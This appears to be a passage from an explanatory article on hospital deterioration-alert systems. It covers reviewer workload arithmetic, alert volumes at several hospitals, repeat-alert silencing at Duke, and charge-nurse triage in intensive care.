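If a bedside clinician needs five minutes to check an alert and a reviewer passes on one alert in five, the reviewer has to take less than four minutes per alert to save time overall. If the reviewer takes six minutes, the total rises to seven minutes per alert, but the bedside clinician spends an average of only one minute per alert and has four-fifths fewer interruptions. That may be worthwhile if the reviewer has protected time, but may not be if the reviewer is a response nurse who also has to run to emergencies.

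The number of alerts determines whether one reviewer can keep up. In the Korean hospital, 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered at least one alert in a year, or about eight admissions a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 80 minutes a day. In Stanford's wards, 771 patients reached the threshold in 22 months, or just over one a day. These counts leave out repeat alerts for the same patient, but they are far below the hundreds of monitor alarms a single intensive care bed can produce. Stanford set its threshold for a positive predictive value of 20 per cent, so about four in five of its alerts would be false.

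The response team's workload at RWJBarnabas clearly rose, with visits during about 12 more of every 100 high-risk hospital stays. Anderson told Southwick that too many calls distract staff and create unnecessary work. Intensive care transfers did not rise significantly, which suggests that the teams did not simply pass the work on to another unit, although ward nurses may have had more to do after each visit.

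Hospitals can also limit repeat alerts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) describes a separate Duke system for general deterioration that updates every 20 minutes and pages staff when a patient's risk is above a threshold. It then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. For a patient who stays above the threshold all day, this rule cuts the number of pages from 72 to four. However, a patient whom staff judged stable at noon may get much worse at two o'clock without setting off another page. A large rise in the score during the silence should therefore end it early. RWJBarnabas is now studying alerts for rapidly rising scores, which could serve this purpose.

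An intensive care unit would need a different reviewer, because the specialists a ward summons are already there. The charge nurse, who coordinates the shift, could check high scores before anyone interrupts the bedside nurse. Unlike the Duke nurse on the telephone, the charge nurse could walk to the bed and see whether a sensor had slipped. This would work only if there were few enough alerts for the charge nurse to make that walk each time. An alert for a child who might arrest within minutes would still have to go straight to the bedside nurse.
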